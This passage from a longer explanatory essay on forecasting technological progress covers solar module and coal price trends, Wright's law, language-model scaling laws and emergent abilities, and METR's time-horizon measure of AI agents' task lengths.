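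The hindcasts also provide some evidence about structural breaks. Forecast errors shrank as the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 16. If rates of improvement often changed permanently, older data would make forecasts worse and a short record would work best. Several technologies in the data did have clear breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

Over long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. The bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and few records are long enough to test it beyond that. Tsai and colleagues report the opposite from a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than both experts and trend models predicted. Forecasters can't reliably correct for the bias using these results, because its direction seems to depend on the technologies and the period.

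### The solar forecast after 13 years

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price up to 2030 from 33 past yearly changes, which had an average fall of about 10% and a volatility of 0.15. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The median forecast is for the logarithm of the price to fall by 1.7 over the 17 years, with a standard deviation of about 1.03. There is a 5% probability that the price will be at least as high as in 2013, which would be 1.65 or more standard deviations above the median. With independent shocks, the probability would be just over 1%. With a fixed trend line and typical deviations of 30%, it would be practically zero.

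The table compares forecasts calculated from the published formula with observed prices in 2013 dollars. The conversion adjusts for US inflation of somewhat more than a third since 2013.

| Year | Median forecast | 68% interval | 95% interval | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.11–0.56 | $0.05–1.27 | about $0.07 in December |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.09–0.53 | $0.04–1.25 | about $0.10 in May |
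| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | $0.02–1.18 | |

The observed prices are for a common type of two-sided module in Europe. pv Europe's *PV Index* (2026) gives €0.095 per watt for January, up 8% from the month before, so the December price was about €0.088. PV Tech's *European solar module prices climb as buyer confidence rebounds* (2026) gives €0.125 for May, or $0.14 before adjusting for inflation.

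Modules therefore became cheaper than the median forecast, but both prices were within the 95% interval. The price would have to rise about eightfold in four years to return to its 2013 level by 2030. If it does not, we still could not tell from that one outcome whether a forecaster should have put the probability of a return at 1% or 15%.

The comparison is also rough because the forecast was for average selling prices over a year, whereas these are prices from one month in one region. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), a widely used long series, combines three sources and uses European prices from 2010 onwards.

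Some of the fall may reflect competition more than better technology, because manufacturers with too much capacity cut their prices. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 factories could make 1,635 gigawatts of modules a year, while customers installed 697 gigawatts that year.

Prices then rose in early 2026, partly because China ended a tax concession for exporters on 1 April and buyers rushed to order before then, as pv Europe's *Solar prices steady, new risks loom* (2026) explains. Silver, which manufacturers use in solar cells, had also become more expensive. A sales executive quoted in PV Tech's *European solar PV module price increase in March 2026 ‘may prove temporary’* (2026) put the direct cost of the tax change at only about 9%. TaiyangNews' *Solar Module Prices Stabilize As Back-Contact Demand Grows* (2026) reports that prices had largely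 stopped rising by July. The random walk allows for shocks like these, but they show that a price can change considerably while the technology stays the same.

Cheap modules don't guarantee equally cheap electricity. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports, using figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), that installing a solar plant cost an average of $0.67 per watt in 2025. At $0.14 per watt, modules would be about a fifth of that. The average lifetime cost of the electricity rose from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025. A different global benchmark, cited by Jäger-Waldau, fell to a record low of $36 per megawatt-hour for panels that do not follow the sun.

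In IRENA's report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) expect solar costs to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly than before. Nagy and colleagues' earlier fixed-line forecast put electricity from household solar systems at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, and a slower decline would make that less likely. Large plants, which usually produce electricity more cheaply, still averaged 4.4 cents in 2025. But the forecast's expected error range was 0.4 to 11 cents, which would include almost any plausible price.

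Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth of solar output, without tested intervals, and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Like Kurzweil's solar forecast, this one is about to fail. The panels in place at the end of 2025 can produce at most about an eighth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that output was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential curve. Still, solar output grew faster than many official forecasts had predicted, because they kept assuming a slowdown.

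### Why coal and nuclear power did not get cheaper

The same method doesn't predict improvement for every technology. After adjusting for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Its price has varied by a factor of about three over 150 years, and the record is consistent with a random walk without drift. The best forecast is therefore today's price, with an interval that widens the further ahead the forecast goes.

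Physics gives a reason to expect a limit on how far the cost of coal-fired electricity can fall. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) examines the components of that cost separately. According to Farmer and Lafond's summary, power plants became cheaper to build until about 1980 and then more expensive. Fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost, and plants turn only about a third of its energy into electricity. Doubling that efficiency would only halve the fuel cost, whereas the cost of solar modules halved about every seven and a half years.

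Nuclear power began commercially in the 1950s, like solar cells, but its electricity became two to three times as expensive over the period studied. A forecaster who assumed that new technologies always get cheaper would have been wrong about the direction of the price. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were also too low, by about a factor of three. The trend in the data would have been a better guide than either that assumption or the expert forecasts.

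### Progress by time or by production

Moore's law in these studies means that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, which for computer chips was also an industry target. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

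cost = constant × (cumulative production)^ω

For solar modules, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates ω at −0.38, which means the cost falls by about 23% with each doubling of the total number made. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things, and the total made is a rough indicator of how much they have learned.

Nagy and colleagues compared six such rules in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based only on annual production, on the theory that larger factories lower costs, did worse when forecasting a short time ahead. Another rule, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well, but its hindcast errors were large and erratic, which is a sign of overfitting, so the team left it out of the final comparison.

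The near-tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r while cost changes exponentially at rate μ. Then the logarithm of cost is also a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of cumulative production, with slope

ω = μ/r

For solar modules, −0.121 divided by 0.318 gives −0.38, the same as the direct estimate. Nagy and colleagues found similar agreement across their data, because production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology.

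Annual production can fluctuate a lot, but cumulative production is much smoother. If annual production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about 22% as much as that of annual production. Cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, which makes the two laws hard to distinguish with data of this kind.

Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies and found that their errors were usually similar in direction and size. Wright's law did slightly better, but a real forecaster would also have to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily outweigh the gain. In their solar forecast, Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production would grow by about 37% a year. According to Jäger-Waldau, annual production grew by 29.6% a year between 2014 and 2025. Module prices still fell faster than the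 11% a year they had forecast.

The two laws predict different outcomes if a government doubles its orders for a new product. If cost depends only on time, the extra orders won't make it fall faster. Under Wright's law they will, provided that production causes the savings. The correlation between production and cost doesn't prove that it does, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. A trend can therefore give good forecasts under normal conditions and still be a poor guide to what happens when someone deliberately changes the pace of production.

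### The technologies left out

One objection is that the study removed technologies that had failed to improve. A forecaster with six years of data cannot know whether the full record will later show significant progress. If a product became cheaper for five years and then stalled for fifteen, it might fail the test for significant progress. The study would then exclude it, along with all the forecasts that wrongly predicted further progress.

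Farmer and Lafond checked how much the choice of technologies mattered by repeatedly removing a random half of the 53, and the errors grew in the same way each time. This does not answer the objection, because every remaining technology had passed the same selection. A much better test would be to run the hindcasts on all 66 and compare the errors for the 13 excluded technologies with those for the 53.

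Nagy and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they required at least ten years of data but not an improving trend. Refined sugar was among the products they could forecast best, and it is one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond later dropped. A technology can be predictable because its cost hardly changes. Selecting for improvement is therefore a smaller problem for the claim that costs follow a random walk with a steady drift than for the claim that technologies generally improve. The 53 technologies cannot support the second claim, because they were included only if they improved.

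The sample was already selective before the statistical test, because the database consists largely of cost curves that earlier researchers had published, and researchers are more likely to study a product that is succeeding. Many inventions never reached the market, so nobody recorded ten years of their costs. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably have a "strong sample bias". They also dropped electric cookers because production had not grown. The reported error rates therefore apply to technologies already established and improving, like solar modules in 2013. They would be too low for a technology that has only just appeared.

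### When the measure is capability

A unit of cost has to describe the same thing throughout the record, which is difficult for some products. A television today is much better than one from the 1950s, so the price of "one television" understates the progress. Capability is even harder to measure consistently, because researchers replace a test once it becomes too easy. A series that joins several tests depends on how its makers matched their scales, and any matching error looks like progress or stagnation.

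The random walk also suits the logarithm of a cost better than it suits a test score. A cost can keep halving without reaching zero, and a 10% shock changes the logarithm by the same amount at any level. A percentage score has a ceiling, so a forecaster would first have to convert it to a scale without one. Records of the best system so far are even harder to model this way, because the error formula assumes symmetrical shocks and these records can only rise or stay flat, while prices move both ways.

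Forecasters would also have to calibrate their intervals again for capabilities, because intervals that worked for the prices of chemicals and solar modules may not work for capabilities. They would need many capability series with long records, and the series would have to be reasonably independent. That is doubtful if all of them depend on the same few companies, computer chips and research methods.

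In a random walk, the estimated slope depends only on the first and last results, so more frequent testing cannot make up for a short history. Testing systems monthly rather than yearly over three years improves the estimate of the volatility but not of the slope. If the same formula applied to a capability, two-thirds of the squared error in a six-year forecast from three years of data would come from misjudging the slope, however often researchers had tested.

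## Predicting a language model's loss before training it

Language model developers can partly avoid the problem of short records. They can train a series of small models, plot each model's loss against the amount of computation used to train it (its compute), and extend the curve to a model so expensive that they will train it only once. They do not need decades of records because the curve plots loss against compute instead of time.

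They are best at predicting the loss, a model's average error in predicting text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero. Developers average this loss over a large body of text.

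### How compute lowers the loss

As the compute C increases, the loss L tends to follow a formula called a scaling law:

L = a × C^(−b) + c

Developers estimate the constants a, b and c from small models. More compute can reduce all of the loss except c, which remains because even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word.

If b is 0.05, using ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible part takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

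*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites loss curves that stay regular over a range of more than ten million to one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares compute, training data and model size to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The loss falls as predicted if developers increase all three in the right proportions, but a shortage of any one limits the gain.

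### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula to smaller models, each trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

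Extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 covers a fairly small change in the loss. If b is 0.05, the reducible part would fall by only 37%. The 1960 population forecast, by contrast, covered a great deal of growth in a short time.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write working programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, based on smaller models' results. It then used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to predict the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) for each group. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

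The method cannot forecast success on problems that small models never solve, because there is no pass rate to extrapolate. These are often the problems people most want to know about.

Earlier language models did worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), good bets win and bad bets lose in all the examples the model sees first, but it is then asked about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won.

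OpenAI's forecasts are strong evidence that a developer can predict its own model's loss, but weaker evidence about forecasting in general. The company reported its own success on a single model, GPT-4, and kept the model's size and compute secret, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. It also gave no advance forecast for most of the results that attracted attention, such as GPT-4's score in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

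### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that the loss of large models is predictable but their specific abilities are not. Their clearest example was adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. In a family of Google models, the share of generated programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model size doubled, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

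They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day. The loss averages over everything in the text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it, so a model can suddenly become good at them with almost no effect on the total. Like Kurzweil's argument about the gas and its molecules, this explains how a smooth total can contain sudden changes, but not when a particular ability will appear.

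Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance typically stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, counts 137 such abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do the same simple arithmetic. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design, beat chance using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. So failure at one scale was poor evidence that a larger model would also fail, even for the model's developers.

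### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 three Stanford researchers disputed that these jumps were real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of them come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and an answer counts only when every step is right, then

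chance of success = p^n

| Accuracy per step | Success on five steps | Success on ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

As a model's accuracy per step improves steadily from 80% to 95%, its error rate halves twice. Its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden new ability. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with 50% accuracy per step solves about one ten-step problem in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of solving none in a test of 100 problems.

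Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes. On four-digit addition, accuracy jumped when they required the whole answer to be right, but the improvement was smooth when they counted wrong digits. With many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above zero on the strict measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough rule.

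### What the scoring explanation leaves open

The strict rule is the right one for many practical purposes. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a user who needs ten correct steps gains little from a model that usually manages eight. Gradual improvement can therefore produce a real jump in usefulness.

A forecaster should be able to predict the jump by extrapolating the accuracy per step, which changes smoothly, and raising it to the tenth power, but this magnifies small errors in the forecast. If the forecast is 90% per step and the true figure is 93%, the model completes all ten steps 48% of the time instead of the predicted 35%. The formula also assumes that errors on different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors admit is not true.

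Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". They saw the loss on six emergent tasks improve while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use this to predict where accuracy would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur in classification tasks, which have no long chain of steps. The Stanford team answered that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets no credit for nearly preferring the right option. On several such tasks, the jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gives to the options.

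Some of the same researchers later found that smooth scores can still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through each stage of scoring. For about 90% of the questions on a science test, the logarithm of the probability that the models assigned to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When the researchers compared the right answer only with the wrong options on offer, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to 40%.

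For example, a larger model may raise the probability of the right option from 20% to 30% and that of a tempting wrong option from 10% to 35%. It then chooses the wrong option, even though the right one has become more probable. Forecasters therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, even if they measure performance with the Brier score.

Other studies found jumps that remain under different scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well. On some tasks, performance improved only after the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. A forecaster who has results only from models with losses above that level cannot find the level by extrapolating from them.

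Chance also affects whether a model succeeds at a task, because training starts from random numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same model that differed only in these numbers. On some tasks, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden jumps in ability to the moment in training when a model learns which earlier words to use for the task.

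This second study used ten copies of each model, and the models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If the largest models behave the same way, a forecaster could predict how likely a model is to have an ability, but not whether a particular model will have it. Developers train their most expensive models only once, so they cannot average over many copies.

### How often forecasts of task scores succeed

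Much recent research is about how well developers can predict task scores rather than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether each score followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they jumped, fell, rose before falling, varied erratically or showed no trend.

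The results also depended on seemingly harmless details. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues conclude that developers have to confirm a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it. Researchers still lack a theory that explains when scaling will be predictable.

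The 61% of tasks that failed the straight-line test may still be predictable, because they could follow another curve. The earlier study also found that the average over many tasks was easier to predict than individual tasks, as the weather analogy would suggest.

A more favourable result comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments and predicted scores on 12 popular benchmarks directly from compute. Earlier methods had predicted the loss first and then the score from the loss, which let errors accumulate. Their formula is

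−log(score) = A / C^α

where the score is a fraction between 0 and 1, after correcting for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit, the average error was 2 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics.

These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a short distance. The team trained all the models with the same method and excluded results less than five points above guessing from the fit. This exclusion makes the fit more stable, but it also removes the region where sudden abilities would begin. A developer planning a somewhat larger version of an existing model can probably rely on such a formula, but it is much less useful for predicting which entirely new abilities will appear after a thousandfold increase in scale.

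In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly forecasts get worse as the compute gap between the fitted models and the target grows. In a hindcast on the Pythia family of models, they used the results of models trained with less compute to predict how often the largest would solve school mathematics problems. The forecast was reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The typical error was then about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so for a forecast of 10% the actual rate might be 8% or 13%. When all the fitted models were below that threshold, both the errors and the estimated constants became unreliable.

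They found a more stable relationship between the pass rate and the probability a model assigns to a reference solution. Its constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute. But to use this relationship for a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster must first predict the probability that model will assign to the reference solutions.

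*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts test scores from three general ability factors instead of compute. The factors are calculated from the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. They predicted scores on other tests better than compute did, including tests of some abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. This method has a similar limitation, because someone forecasting a future model would still have to estimate its factors.

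Some researchers have stopped looking for one formula that fits all tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past results of many models and uses it to continue the accuracy curve of a new one. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve. The forecasts are more accurate, but forecasters have less to check, because the network provides no mechanism that would show when a trend is about to end.

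### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Scaling laws for loss describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This can make the model much better at solving problems without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so even a perfect forecast of the loss could miss much of the progress.

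This second stage has grown quickly from a small base, so its early growth rate is a poor guide to later years. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3. For one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the stage used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. A developer starting from that share could increase it tenfold and still use more compute on pre-training, but after a second tenfold increase the new stage would use nearly four times as much as pre-training.

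According to Khatri and colleagues, developers had no established way to predict the results of reinforcement learning. They proposed a sigmoid for the pass rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls the steepness. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time and predicted the next 50,000 closely.

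But the ceiling depended on the training method. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. A forecast can therefore be right about one method and still underestimate what developers will achieve, because they may switch to a better one.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this sigmoid with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were highly reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. Most training runs stop long before the sigmoid flattens, so good short-range forecasts are little evidence of which curve will hold further ahead.

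Developers can also improve results by using more inference compute, which is the computation a model performs while answering. The model can reason at greater length or make several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. Making several attempts helps most when a computer can check the answers, as it often can with programs. Otherwise, someone still has to recognise the correct attempt.

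A model's apparent limits can depend on how many attempts it gets at each problem. In the Pythia hindcast, the curve for a single attempt levelled off at a pass rate of about 14%, even with unlimited training compute. With about 100 attempts per problem, that ceiling disappeared. A score is therefore meaningful only alongside the inference compute used to produce it, and a forecast of future scores has to assume how much people will pay for each answer.

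### Forecasts by compute and forecasts by date

A scaling law predicts the loss or score that a certain kind of model will reach if a developer trains it with a certain amount of compute. OpenAI could make such a forecast for GPT-4 because it knew how much compute it was using to train the model. A forecast for a calendar date must also predict how much developers will spend, how much compute that money will buy and how quickly algorithms will improve. Wright's law has the same limitation because its forecasts depend on how much is produced.

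A better algorithm reaches the same result with less compute, so forecasters can multiply the growth in compute by the gain from algorithms to get the growth in effective compute. Suppose a scaling law correctly predicts that some score requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. The table shows how long it would take to reach that much at a few made-up growth rates.

| Growth in compute per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years until 1,000 times |
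|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 10 times | 3.0 |
| 4 times | 1.25 times | 5 times | 4.3 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 5 times | 4.3 |
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 2.5 times | 7.5 |

The same scaling law gives dates more than four years apart, and slower growth in compute would delay them all. Even if a forecaster correctly predicts when a model will reach the score, that score might not be high enough for the event they want to predict.

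Spending also responds to the forecasts. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws make large models a safer investment because developers can estimate the return before spending the money. The laws resemble the chip industry's roadmaps in this respect. But investors pay for useful abilities, not low loss, so spending could fall short even if loss declines exactly as predicted.

Changes in algorithms can also make a conditional forecast out of date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of public models to estimate the score threshold that the top 2% reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this threshold to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the threshold hardly moved, and the share of new models below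 it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

In competition mathematics, however, the boundary kept rising, so a forecast from compute alone was soon too low. Mathematics is also one of the areas where post-training helps most, since models that have only been pre-trained score far below the boundary there but close to it on tests of knowledge. The stability on the other benchmarks is less impressive given that, across all six, a forecast that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the one that used it. The test also covered only models within the range of compute already observed, so it is weak evidence about much larger ones.

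## The length of software tasks AI agents can complete

A scaling law can predict when AI will reach a given level of performance only if someone also forecasts spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids those forecasts by plotting what the best systems can do against their release dates. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so the measure has a familiar unit, unlike most benchmark scores.

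The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the resulting chart to Moore's law and describes investors searching it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. AI companies compete for the longest time horizon and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, hoping to keep the line rising. Like the chip industry's roadmaps, the chart may therefore help produce the growth it records.

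### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. The task set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

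METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

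Next, an AI agent, which is a model with tools for writing and running programs, attempts each task several times. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Large families of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that twenty versions of one problem do not dominate the fit.

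The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI system can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

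### Why the 80% time horizon is much shorter

Setting the probability to 80% in the formula gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR reports a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and an 80% one of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The table shows the whole curve for these values.

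| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The gap between the 50% and 80% figures differs between systems. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the 80% figure is about a quarter of the 50% figure.

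The curve falls slowly because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts had identical results, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Extra attempts therefore help less than the independence formula for inference compute suggests.

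Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, which can raise the main figure, the 50% time horizon. METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### The series and its doubling times

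METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems. The table combines some of these estimates with later ones.

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
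| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to the chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The intervals mainly show how much an estimate could change with a different set of tasks. When two systems attempt the same tasks, most of that variation affects both estimates similarly, so we can be more confident that Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5 than the overlapping intervals suggest. The estimates in hours are much less certain than the ranking.

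The last two rows also come from a slightly different calculation. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program penalised steep curves. This lowered the 50% time horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones, which made progress look somewhat faster. The correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%. The other values in the table and the doubling times below predate the correction.

METR fits its trend to frontier systems, those that were the best available when released. It originally estimated that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the larger suite, the doubling time was 196 days over the full period, 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, since the old suite had given 165 days for systems released since 2023.

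METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That comparison used only the same data used to fit the curves. METR also declined to fit a sigmoid, because early data barely constrain its ceiling.

### How the fitting window sets the forecast

Anyone extending the chart has to decide how much past data to include. Every forecast in the table starts from a task length of 12 hours in February 2026, and only the doubling time differs.

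| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for February 2027 | Forecast for February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours | 159 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours | about 3,500 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the forecasts for 2028 range from tasks that take four weeks to tasks that take about 20 months, even though all three rates come from the same chart. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who uses the series to predict when programming will be automated.

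Choosing a window means judging whether the trend had a structural break. If the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 permanently changed how fast systems improve, including older data will make the forecast too slow. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was unusually fast by chance, using only the short window will make it too fast. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both other estimates.

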